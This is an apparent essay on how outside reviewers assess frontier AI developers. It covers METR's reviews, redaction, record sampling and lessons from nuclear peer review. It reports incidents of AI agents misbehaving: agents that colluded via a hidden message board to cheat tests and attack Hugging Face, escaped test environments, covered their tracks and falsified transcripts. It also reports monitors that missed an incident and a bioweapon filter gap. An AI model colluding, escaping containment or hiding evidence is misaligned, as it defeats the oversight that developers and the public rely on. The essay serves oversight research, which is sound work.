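Outside reviewers had already looked at a closely related danger. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and studied how the companies used and monitored them. METR judged that AI agents inside a developer could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it highly robust against security measures. It expected the danger to grow substantially in the coming months. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* notes that METR also flagged the risk of "collusion".

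METR published this warning on 19 May, seven weeks before the July message board appeared. The warning only partly matches what happened, because METR was asking about agents that set up their own operation, while the July agents were running in tests OpenAI had started and joined forces to cheat. One of the investigators later wrote a post called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. So experts had imagined the general danger, but at least one of them didn't expect the form it took.

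This shouldn't count as a failed review, because METR's assessment period ended in mid-March, about two months before the first notes appeared, and METR hadn't declared the agents harmless. METR also lists an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June. But evaluating one model's abilities doesn't necessarily reveal what hundreds of copies will do together, and a different, unreleased model drove the attack. To catch this hazard, a review would have to cover internal models, groups of agents and the shared services that connect them.

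A review could also miss a hazard if its criteria define misalignment too narrowly. Zvi points out that Anthropic's analysis of misalignment covers harm that a model causes on purpose, and leaves out sloppy work and honest mistakes. Zvi thinks most of the damage at OpenAI was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. A reviewer who used a definition like Anthropic's could examine the right agents and still exclude much of their behaviour as out of scope.

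Criteria can also omit a whole subject, even when the hazard is well known. According to ai.rud.is, offensive hacking isn't one of the four dangers that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to assess, so the August report has no chapter on it. Yet hacking incidents led the company to raise its rating for misalignment risk. Zvi understands the argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough to belong on the list, but finds the omission odd.

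### The gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards

In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the automatic filters that block its models from helping someone make a biological weapon. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026, the filters didn't work on the platforms where people hired through outside vendors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company's August risk report at length, and ai.rud.is gives the same figures from its own reading of the report.

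A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging, so there was no record of the conversations the filters would have flagged.

Anthropic later had another of its models read every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the others came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring if the model flagged the right conversations.

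The gap was still open when Anthropic published its previous risk report in February. That report's contents list includes a section on "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which work on many subjects. So Anthropic was analysing how people might defeat its filters while tens of thousands of people were using models without filters. The company now says the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

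People who work with safety equipment know that a safeguard can be off without anyone noticing, so the general hazard was not new. The February analysis missed it because it left out a platform where people used the models. A checklist could have caught the gap if it had required the developer to list every way people reach its models and show that the filter worked on each. A reviewer could also have asked how many conversations the filter had flagged on each platform. It would have been suspicious to find no record of flagged conversations from a platform with millions of exchanges.

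There is no sign that an outsider looked. METR (2026) reviewed only the February report's section on automated research. The Next Web and Zvi both note that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report but hadn't done so. This episode therefore can't count as a failed review either. Even a reviewer of the February chapters on biological weapons could easily have missed the problem by checking only the written arguments, because the chapters didn't mention the platforms.

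Anthropic concluded that the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That seems right, and it applies at least as much to developers that haven't searched for such gaps.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

If one reviewer can miss a hazard, the obvious answer is to send two. How much the second one helps depends on whether they miss things for the same reasons. Nuclear engineers face this problem with backup equipment. Two emergency generators protect a plant well against a random breakdown but poorly against a flood that reaches both. To estimate how often both will fail, engineers use a formula called the beta-factor model, which works for reviewers too:

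P(both miss) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The symbols mean the following:

- P(both miss) is the probability that neither reviewer notices the hazard.
- q is the probability that any one reviewer misses it.
- β, the Greek letter beta, is the share of q that comes from a cause common to both reviewers, such as the same training or the same checklist.
- (1 − β)q is the probability that a reviewer misses the hazard for reasons of their own. The formula squares it because both reviewers must fail separately.

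Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of two reviewers has a 40 per cent chance of missing a hazard, so q = 0.4. If the reviewers are independent, β is 0 and both miss the hazard with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If half of the miss probability has a shared cause, β is 0.5. The shared part is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the separate part is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so both miss the hazard with probability 0.24. The second reviewer still reduces the chance of a miss from 0.4 to 0.24, but the two both miss the hazard 1.5 times as often as independent reviewers would.

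Adding more reviewers of the same kind soon stops making a difference. The next table extends the calculation by raising the separate part to the power of the number of reviewers.

| Number of reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

In the right-hand column, the probability can never fall below 0.2, which is the probability of a failure with a shared cause. The formula is an approximation for rare failures, and an exact calculation for two reviewers on the same assumptions gives 0.25 instead of 0.24. A much larger uncertainty is that nobody knows β for AI reviewers. Engineers can estimate it for generators from records of past failures, but AI reviews have no comparable record.

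β also depends on the hazard. If nobody in the field has imagined it, nearly all of the miss probability is shared, and a second reviewer from the same field adds almost nothing. The clogged strainers at Barsebäck were nearly such a hazard. But if the hazard is a careless slip in a log, reviewers probably miss it mostly for separate reasons, so a second reviewer is worth adding.

AI reviews already have several possible shared sources of error. METR assessed all four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*, investigated the Hugging Face incident and has agreed to investigate Anthropic's test breaches. It may well be the best-qualified organisation for each job, but anything its staff tend to overlook could go unnoticed at every company it reviews. Similarly, a contractor's mistakes could affect every developer that uses it.

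Reviewers may also depend on the same AI tools. METR had so many transcripts from OpenAI that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as "often-unreliable". Anthropic's first search for breaches also relied on an AI agent, and missed a batch. New monitors that Anthropic tried out, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Two review teams that use the same model to read transcripts could both miss the same passage, even if their members have nothing in common.

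### Do insiders notice more?

Insiders may notice anomalies that a visiting reviewer would miss, because they watch the systems every day and know what normal activity looks like. An outside team is there for only days or weeks. In OpenAI's timeline, for example, one internal team saw signs of the message board in late May, and others responded to an alert in June and a takeover of the shared service in July. An outsider would have needed luck to be there on any of those days.

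But noticing an anomaly only helps if someone recognises what it means. According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still hadn't understood the significance of the agents' communication. The hacking tests resumed two days after staff had shut down the compromised service. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. METR's investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and didn't cover the earlier incidents in training, so this account of the warnings is OpenAI's own.

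Outsiders noticed some problems before the developers did. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its systems. At Anthropic, an outside tip in April 2026 revealed that a few contractors had gained access to models they weren't supposed to use, The Next Web reports. But these outsiders weren't reviewers, and the victim of an attack is much more likely to notice it than a reviewer visiting the company it came from.

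Insiders are therefore the people who see the anomalies, but that doesn't make outside review unnecessary. A reviewer who visited OpenAI in June could have asked staff for the strangest things agents had done in the past month, then traced who had heard about each one and what they had decided. Members of the team that saw the message board could have described it, if they felt free to. The reviewer could then have looked into why a report of unauthorised internet access had gone no further, without having to imagine agents organising an attack, so even a process auditor with little knowledge of AI could have done the work.

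It's less clear that the same questions would have worked at Anthropic. The company says nobody there or at Irregular knew about the open connection before its search in July, but someone could have seen odd network traffic without understanding the cause. Casar asked whether anyone at either company had noticed anything unusual before 23 July but, according to his follow-up letter, Anthropic didn't address the question in its reply.

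## What can reviewers learn when the developer controls the information?

A reviewer who visited OpenAI in June 2026 could have learned about the agents' message board only by meeting someone from the team that had seen it. Invited reviewers depend on the host for access to documents, models and staff, and often for permission to publish. A host can distort a review without lying, and sometimes without meaning to, for example by forgetting that a batch of records exists.

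### Where the host has influence

The developer usually decides what an invited review covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed a report in which Anthropic had already defined sabotage and listed nine ways it might lead to a catastrophe. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4 added little risk in any of the nine. But Anthropic's report wasn't meant to cover other dangers, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons, so METR's agreement doesn't extend to them. METR later wrote that outsiders should also do their own assessments, which might start from different threats.

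The developer also supplies the list of models. In the November 2026 assessment of research speed at Anthropic, METR knew the unreleased models only by codenames the company had given it, and understood that staff used other names internally, The Indian Express reports. METR could drop any model from its calculation to see whether the result held, but it couldn't add a model it hadn't been told about. If a developer left out its strongest model, the measured pace of progress would probably be too low, and reviewers who didn't know the internal names would struggle to use other documents to find the missing model. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and its list even included an unreleased model from 2022.

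Interviews raise a similar problem. METR spoke to "key employees" in 2025 and to about 15 key staff in 2026. They were probably the right people to explain how fast research was moving, since few others would understand the data. A reviewer looking for safety lapses might learn more from a contractor or from the engineer who was on call when an alert came in. In 2025 METR also asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the sabotage report or the documents behind it. This was sensible, but a company can report only the complaints it knows about, and an employee who distrusts the managers may have complained to somebody else.

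Reviewers can learn some facts only by asking the host. They arrive after training is over, so they can't watch it. METR had to ask Anthropic how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and whether training might have discouraged the model from writing down suspicious reasoning. Internal records can support such answers, but the host also holds those records.

The number of issues a review lists can depend on its timing, because the developer can revise its report while reviewers are still reading it. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. Anthropic fixed many of these, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. The fixes improved the report, but the earlier count, which METR gives in a footnote, is better evidence of how well Anthropic assesses its own risks without help.

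In March 2026 METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's next sabotage report, one dated 11 February and a revision it received on 3 March. It published both reviews before Anthropic had updated the public report, and promised another if the update affected its opinions. METR again published two versions of its review in May. This is a careful way to review a report that is still changing, though readers have to work out which review belongs to which version.

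Finally, the host may control what the public reads, both in its own report and in the reviewers'. Zvi thought better of Anthropic after reading its August 2026 risk report because he presumed the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of the public report can't check this. Anthropic gave its own model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to assess the report's honesty. According to the Russian news report *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the model wrote that the report was mostly candid, but that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that the most informative incident was missing.

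Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it, so the omission was disclosed. The most informative incident also isn't necessarily the worst one. But readers still know only that something important is missing, not what it is, and they learned this from a reviewer that Anthropic built, instructed and supplied with documents.

### What a sample of records can show

Reviewers can rarely read every record, so they read a sample. Who picks the sample can matter more than its size.

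Suppose a developer holds a very large number of test records, and 1 per cent of them show a model doing something it shouldn't. A reviewer draws 300 at random. Each record has a 0.99 chance of being clean, so the chance that all 300 are clean is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, which is about 0.05. The chance of finding at least one problem is what remains:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If none of 300 randomly chosen records shows a problem, the reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of all the records would show one.

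If the host chooses the 300, no such figure holds. Say the host has 10,000 records and 100 of them are bad. A reviewer could read 3,000 records chosen from the 9,900 clean ones and find nothing. But an honest host might do better than chance. If the reviewer asks for the 300 most worrying records, engineers who know the system well might hand over most of the bad ones. If the selection is clean, though, the reviewer can't tell whether the host has no bad records or has withheld them.

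A random draw can also fail by accident if the list it comes from is incomplete. Anthropic's monitoring logs, for example, left out the traffic that bypassed its biological filters. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* notes that staff could find this traffic only by going back to the raw transcripts. A reviewer who drew entries at random from the logs could not have picked an affected conversation, and would have needed to ask which conversations were missing.

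Even a random sample from a complete list is poor at finding rare events.

| Share of records with a problem | Chance that 300 random records include one | Random records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | About 300,000 |

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 were rarer than anything in this table. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no case as serious as the four breaches it already knew about. A reviewer sampling a few hundred records would not find such a breach. Finding one requires either a search of all the records, using the host's systems, or a member of staff who tells the reviewer where to look.

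The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise a bad record when they read it. That isn't certain when AI agents write part of the record, as the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation showed. Random sampling protects reviewers against a host that picks favourable records, but it can't reveal information that the records never contained.

### How METR's terms changed between 2025 and 2026

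METR has reviewed AI developers under several different arrangements. The table lists six of its engagements in date order.

| Date | Subject | What METR could use | What readers couldn't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | Its own tests, the model's written reasoning, OpenAI's answers to a checklist | Whether the answers were accurate |
| October 2025 | Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage | The unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, interviews | The checklist answers and some technical details |
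| May 2026 | Automated research, in Anthropic's February report | The report and other non-public material | Non-public evidence behind the report |
| May 2026 | Misalignment risk at four companies | Internal models and information about their use | Little that mattered, according to METR |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, in Anthropic's August report | The internal version of the report | Any differences between the internal and public versions |
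| November 2026 | The speed of research at Anthropic | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

For GPT-5, METR introduced an "assurance checklist" that it used to ask OpenAI to confirm facts METR couldn't observe. If training had taught the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning, for example, METR would have found little by reading it, and only OpenAI would have known why. With a checklist, a company that wants to mislead the reviewer has to answer a direct question falsely instead of just staying quiet. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the evaluation a big step forward but warned that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

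METR used a similar checklist in October 2025 for Anthropic's pilot report. It published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers. It also asked for more detail where an answer or a document raised a concern. For example, it asked about a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early snapshots of the model (versions saved during training) and about how Anthropic had checked that its monitoring worked.

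Anthropic also gave METR existing internal documents. These are usually better evidence than answers prepared for a reviewer, because employees wrote them for colleagues. They included the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. They also included a draft in which Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team critiqued the sabotage report, so METR could see some of the objections that insiders had raised.

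Even with these documents, METR said it had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith. METR wrote that its own practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review", and it expected verification to become more important over time. This limit is significant because such a review can correct an honest developer's mistakes but can't show that the developer is honest.

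For the same review, Anthropic let METR see the report before and after redaction and asked it to comment publicly on the cuts. METR considered four things:

- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public
- whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency
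- whether any of the missing information mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions small and justified on balance. Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers knew that the rest of the text was complete. The only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment concerned how Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differed from earlier models. METR recommended summarizing that material, and Anthropic added some information to the public report. Readers who couldn't see the evidence at least had an outsider's opinion on whether the company was justified in withholding it.

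METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, notes that Anthropic's argument relied on non-public evidence. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

METR's other work that month, the *Frontier Risk Report* on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave readers more assurance. METR said that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redacted information was important to the conclusions. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, told them this was a notice and not a request for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

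It also offered each company a "silent exit option", which presumably meant that a company could withdraw without METR announcing it. This makes companies easier to recruit, but if those that expect a bad result can leave unnoticed, the published report will tend to cover companies with less to fear. A similar bias arises when a host chooses which records reviewers see, because it will tend to choose those that show no problems.

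Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had less information in October 2026 because they relied only on Anthropic's written report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but METR published it without redactions. A veto can do more damage than a redaction because readers can see a redaction and ask what was removed, but they may never learn that a vetoed review exists.

### What METR could reveal in November

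METR set out its approach to transparency in October 2026, shortly before it published the assessment of research speed at Anthropic. Under that approach, a reviewer may be unable to publish the evidence but can still tell readers that some is missing. A German repost of the assessment, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes METR's account of the terms. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR was also free to publish its overall conclusions about risk.

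Anthropic made extensive use of its right to redact. METR had submitted a full report of about 100 pages. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, METR said Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version. METR added a table of the main evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the removed material, but METR said its descriptions covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

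Redacting evidence harms a review less than withholding it. METR saw the redacted evidence and could take it into account, so only readers lose information. Withholding the few items that Anthropic considered too sensitive to show METR may also have affected the conclusions, and a reviewer can't easily judge the importance of a document it hasn't seen.

Across these six engagements, METR published most freely in October 2026, when it had the least access, and faced the heaviest redactions in November, when it had the most. That suggests a trade-off between access and freedom to publish, but a few engagements on different subjects can't establish one. In October 2025, Anthropic made only small cuts even though METR had interviews and internal documents. The heavier redactions in November may reflect the subject, which was the inner workings of Anthropic's research, the information a competitor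 would most want.

### Anthropic's case for redaction

Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He shares METR's concern that AI's dangers grow sooner the faster it improves, and that outsiders can't judge the pace because most of the research happens inside the companies, so he considers independent measurement valuable. He says Anthropic began the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, and that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions.

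But METR had also learned what was driving the speed-up. McCandlish argues that publishing this "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If rivals copied the methods, the whole industry would speed up, and the risks that worried METR would get worse. The information was also commercially sensitive. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and calls this a trade-off. He believes Anthropic made the right decision but says the company is still weighing the pros and cons.

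Safety researchers can't easily dismiss this argument, because the methods that speed up AI research may be dangerous in themselves if more companies use them, whereas many industries keep trade secrets only to protect profits. METR had accepted similar reasons in 2025, when it agreed that the redacted details would plausibly help Anthropic's competitors or posed a risk of misuse.

Developers also worry that a reviewer will leak their secrets to rivals. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so its staff may know confidential information about several competing companies. Even a careful reviewer could give something away by asking one company a question prompted by what another had revealed. In February 2026 METR published a post on how it protects confidential access and information. Without such protection, and without some control over publication, a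 developer would probably show its reviewers less. The November assessment might then have been fully public but based on much weaker evidence.

The argument is strongest for details of method, such as a training technique that a competitor could copy within weeks. It is weaker for the size of the effect. ETV Bharat reports that the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of the acceleration. It is less obvious how a rival could use a more precise number. Perhaps the detailed estimates showed how much each cause contributed, which would help competitors decide where to invest.

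The hardest case is the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic down, which Zvi says Anthropic also redacted. A rival could use the analysis to decide what to build next, but a government could use it to estimate how much time there is to prepare. A simple rule of publishing results and hiding methods wouldn't settle whether to disclose it.

Readers also can't tell whether Anthropic made a particular cut for commercial or safety reasons, because the same cut often serves both. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could have been the largest stock-market listing in history. The planned sale doesn't make McCandlish's argument wrong, but it gives outsiders a reason to want someone other than Anthropic to judge each redaction, as METR had done for the pilot report.

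### How far readers must trust the reviewer

METR wrote of its November assessment that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". By that account, the assessment fell short of Ajeya Cotra's standard, under which readers need to trust investigators' honesty but not their judgement.

Judgement matters especially here because the evidence was so ambiguous that two competent teams could have read the same 100 pages and reached different conclusions. Outsiders also can't settle the dispute over Toby Ord's lower estimate, which depends partly on redacted evidence. Zvi quotes Cotra as writing that, from her reading of METR's report, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The public version of the report omits some findings that might support her conclusion.

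METR has some independence. It is a non-profit funded by donations, and it doesn't accept payment for its assessments. METR says it has a conflict-of-interest policy and discloses in its reports any conflict it can't remove. But it depends on the companies for access, and a company that disliked a report could decline the next review. The companies also give METR free use of their models for its evaluations, research and engineering.

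METR is unusually frank about how this affected its four-company report. It said its work relies on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety.

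Each of these choices is defensible, since any careful author drops a claim they can't support, and a ranking of the four companies might have driven some of them away. But the choices all favour the hosts, and METR made them without any company having to use a formal power. Even a contract that let reviewers publish anything would leave them under pressure to favour their hosts, as long as they hoped to be invited back.

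The November assessment is partial evidence that METR can resist it. METR said Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", an unwelcome criticism. But the main finding was easier for Anthropic to accept, because its chief executive had been calling for slower development since September and evidence of rapid acceleration supported that call. The harder test will be a reviewer's conclusion that the host disputes and that rests mostly on evidence the host can redact.

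### Secrecy for the sake of candour

WANO's confidentiality has a different purpose, which is to get plant staff to speak openly. An operator who knows that a crew regularly skips a step may tell a visiting colleague, but may keep quiet if the admission could reach the regulator or a newspaper. Managers also have less reason to coach their staff before a visit that can't embarrass the company in public.

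This kind of secrecy hides a plant's problems from the public but not from the industry, because other WANO members, including competitors, can read the results and learn from them. Anthropic had nearly the opposite aim when it redacted information to keep it from other developers. A developer therefore can't cite WANO to justify hiding its research methods.

The argument from candour does apply to what an AI company's staff tell reviewers in interviews. Reviewers can protect staff by publishing what they said without naming them. This works well in a large organisation, but less well with about 15 interviewees, some of them specialists in a narrow subject, because colleagues could easily guess who said what.

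Outsiders can't compare confidential reports with public ones, so it is hard to tell how much secrecy increases candour. The public OSART report on Torness shows that a published review can still include critical findings, though the same team might have heard more if the report had been confidential.

The drawbacks of secrecy are easier to see. When a plant's reviews stay secret, people nearby can't find out whether its managers fixed the problems the reviewers found. In Japan, even the regulator couldn't get WANO's reports. Outsiders also can't tell whether peer reviewers are getting better at finding hazards.

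## Which design features would counter these blind spots?

A fully public review can still miss a hazard, because publishing it doesn't change where the reviewers looked. Other features can help, but each addresses only some causes of failure. For example, a confidential interview may reveal an incident that managers have kept quiet, but it won't correct a wrong test score that everyone at the company believes.

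### Checking what the model can do

Reviewers can catch a wrong capability assumption most directly by running their own tests and choosing the tasks, tools and number of attempts. They need to test the strongest model inside the company, which often isn't the one about to go on sale. METR published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. By then Anthropic had finished training at least one of the three unreleased models that, as Rodriguez writes, were better than any the public had seen. Even a perfect evaluation of Opus 5.5 would therefore have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's models.

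Some hazards also arise long before a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. OpenAI's timeline supports this conclusion, though Apollo has an interest in it because it has taken steps to become an embedded evaluator. A LessWrong post, *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, proposes that outsiders assess the training as well. If a model learns to scheme during training and hides it well, the final version may show few signs. The developer's own safety staff are short of time and may have no product reason to look for scheming.

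Developers can provide this kind of access if they want to. Four companies did so for the *Frontier Risk Report* and also let METR read their internal models' unedited reasoning.

But outside testers share some of the developer's problems. Kinniment and colleagues found capabilities harder to measure even in public models, and a visiting team with a few weeks may uncover fewer of a model's capabilities than the engineers who built it. If the developer sees the outsiders' tests in advance, it can train the model to do well on them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to work in secure environments where the company can't watch or influence the tests.

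Reviewers can also ask the developer for a written list of the assumptions its safety case rests on. Each entry should name a result that would prove it wrong. For the invented hacking case, part of the list might look like this:

| Assumption | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|
| The model solves fewer than 20 of the 100 tasks | A run with more attempts or better tools that reaches 20 |
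| Customers can't give the model tools that the testers didn't | A customer who connects it to a command line |
| Monitoring covers every way people reach the model | A platform with traffic but no logs |

A reviewer who read the first two lines would soon ask about attempts and tools. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar design for the risk of scheming, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. Cotra objects that developers' claims are too vague for this. Requiring developers to list results that would disprove their claims partly addresses her objection, because they can't then just write that harm is "unlikely". But it doesn't give anyone a reliable way to measure whether a model would resist human control.

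The list will also leave out whatever seems too obvious to write down. Anthropic's staff believed their contractor's test machines were offline, and they might not have thought of this as an assumption. Reviewers should add their own entries, which takes some knowledge of how other developers have gone wrong.

### Supposing an assumption is false: the European stress tests

Two weeks after the Fukushima accident, the European Council, made up of the leaders of the EU's member states, requested an assessment of what would happen at nuclear plants if events went beyond what the plants were designed to withstand. According to the Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Peer review report* (2012), it was the first multilateral exercise of its kind to cover so many reactors, more than 140 in the EU alone.

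EUbusiness describes three steps:

- Each operator assessed its own plants against a common specification and proposed improvements.
- The national regulator reviewed the operator's work and issued requirements and recommendations.
- Experts from across Europe, including countries without nuclear power, reviewed the national reports.

The specification came from the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), made up of the national regulators and the European Commission. The schedule was tight. According to a document from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC (2014), operators had until the end of October 2011 and regulators until the end of December, and the peer review began the next day. Switzerland and Ukraine also took part. ENSREG and the European Commission's *Stress tests and Peer Review Process* (2012) puts the review team at 80 people from 24 nations.

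Operators had to consider earthquakes, floods and extreme weather, and also suppose that the plant had lost its safety systems. According to World Nuclear News' *Stress tests on the home straight*, one goal was to identify "cliff-edge" factors, beyond which a serious accident would become unavoidable. For example, a plant might get through a 7-metre flood with minor damage but lose all its generators at 8 metres. The operator can discover this cliff edge without knowing how likely an 8-metre flood is. TEPCO could have looked for the cliff edge for its own generators while its specialists were still debating how high a tsunami could be.

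The reviewers finished in April 2012 and named four areas for improvement across Europe. The news article *Final Stress Test Report Highlights Four Main Areas For Improvement* (Dalton, 2012) lists guidance from the association of Western European regulators first. Nuclear Engineering International describes others, including better defences against natural hazards and urgent work on the containment, the structure that holds in radioactive material after the core has failed. Containment matters because it protects people whichever earlier assumption turns out to be wrong. The magazine also reports that many European countries already reassess reactor licences every ten years.

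Most of these plants had presumably hosted WANO reviews before 2011, so the findings suggest that asking a new question can reveal weaknesses that earlier reviews did not address, although the accident had also shown everybody what to look for. According to *The European stress tests*, a page from Germany's environment ministry, the participating countries followed up by presenting their progress and plans at a workshop in April 2013, and supported another peer review of those plans two or three years later.

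The stress tests had their own blind spots. Greenpeace's *Critical Review of EU Stress Test* (2012) objects that they excluded unlikely accidents without first showing that the plants could withstand them. It adds that not all operators had reassessed the hazards at their sites with current methods. Greenpeace opposes nuclear power, but its first objection is serious because a stress test that leaves out whatever the operator considers unlikely still depends on the judgement it was meant to avoid.

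Reviewers could run the same exercise at an AI developer. In the hacking case, they would ask the developer to suppose that the model can solve 60 tasks instead of 12. If a customer used it to break into a bank, would anyone at the company notice, and how soon? Could staff cut off the customer? The developer wouldn't have to agree that 60 is right. Reviewers could then look for the cliff edge, perhaps a level of skill at which the model can disguise an attack well enough to get past the monitoring.

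Exercises of this kind have already tested one safeguard, the monitoring of internal agents. After the March exercise at Anthropic, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system. METR reported in October that they too had found new weaknesses. Both are good evidence that it is worth assuming an agent is hostile and checking whether anyone would catch it.

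Stress tests work less well as paper exercises. Suppose reviewers had asked Anthropic in February 2026 what would happen if its biological filters failed. Staff might have replied that they would see it in the logs, but on the affected platforms the same setting had switched off both the filters and the logging. Reviewers need to turn a safeguard off in a controlled trial and see what else stops working.

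### Looking for hazards that nobody has listed

Reviewers with the same background can fail for the same reason, so a reviewer from a different field can add more than another AI specialist. A network engineer might have tried to load a web page from the contractor's test machine out of habit. An accident investigator might have asked why OpenAI resumed its hacking tests so soon after finding a compromised service. Anthropic has started to involve a wider range of organizations. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, whose staff have experienced an attack by AI agents as its target.

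Outsiders have weaknesses too. They may not know which oddities are normal in AI research, and specialists may dismiss a good question because it uses the wrong terms. Reviewers from another country or company may also think much like the hosts if they trained in the same field, which limits what Europe gained by inviting experts from countries without reactors.

A team can also set aside part of its time, say two days in ten, for a search without a checklist. Reviewers could read raw transcripts, follow up odd remarks from interviews, or run the model in untested conditions, as the UK AI Security Institute did in July. The contract has to allow this, or the host can rule any unexpected question out of scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditors free to adjust the scope as issues emerge. A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, though, because nobody knows what share of the possible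 hazards it covered.

Sharing incident reports lets other companies check for a problem that one company didn't expect. In the nuclear industry, WANO collects and analyses reports of operating experience and sends its members the lessons. AI developers have no equivalent on that scale. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover their tracks.

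METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would need to run the models involved and analyse their training data. They would ask whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training caused the behaviour.

The best evidence for sharing incidents is that Anthropic found its first three breaches within days of OpenAI disclosing the Hugging Face attack. Near-misses, such as an agent trying and failing to reach the internet, could be even more useful to share because they are probably more common and do less harm.

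Sharing helps only companies that act on what they read. TEPCO had studied the floods at Le Blayais and Madras and changed nothing, so reviewers should ask what a developer changed after each incident elsewhere. The logs may also be incomplete. In its October 2026 post *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, METR warns that AI systems have begun to hide evidence, and wants companies to protect their logging tools as carefully as other security-critical systems.

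Finally, a new model, or a new use for an old one, can create a hazard after the reviewers have gone home. Brundage and colleagues propose three speeds of review:

- Auditors examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year.
- A training run, a release or a serious incident triggers a separate review.
- Software monitors fast-changing details, such as the settings of a public service, all the time.

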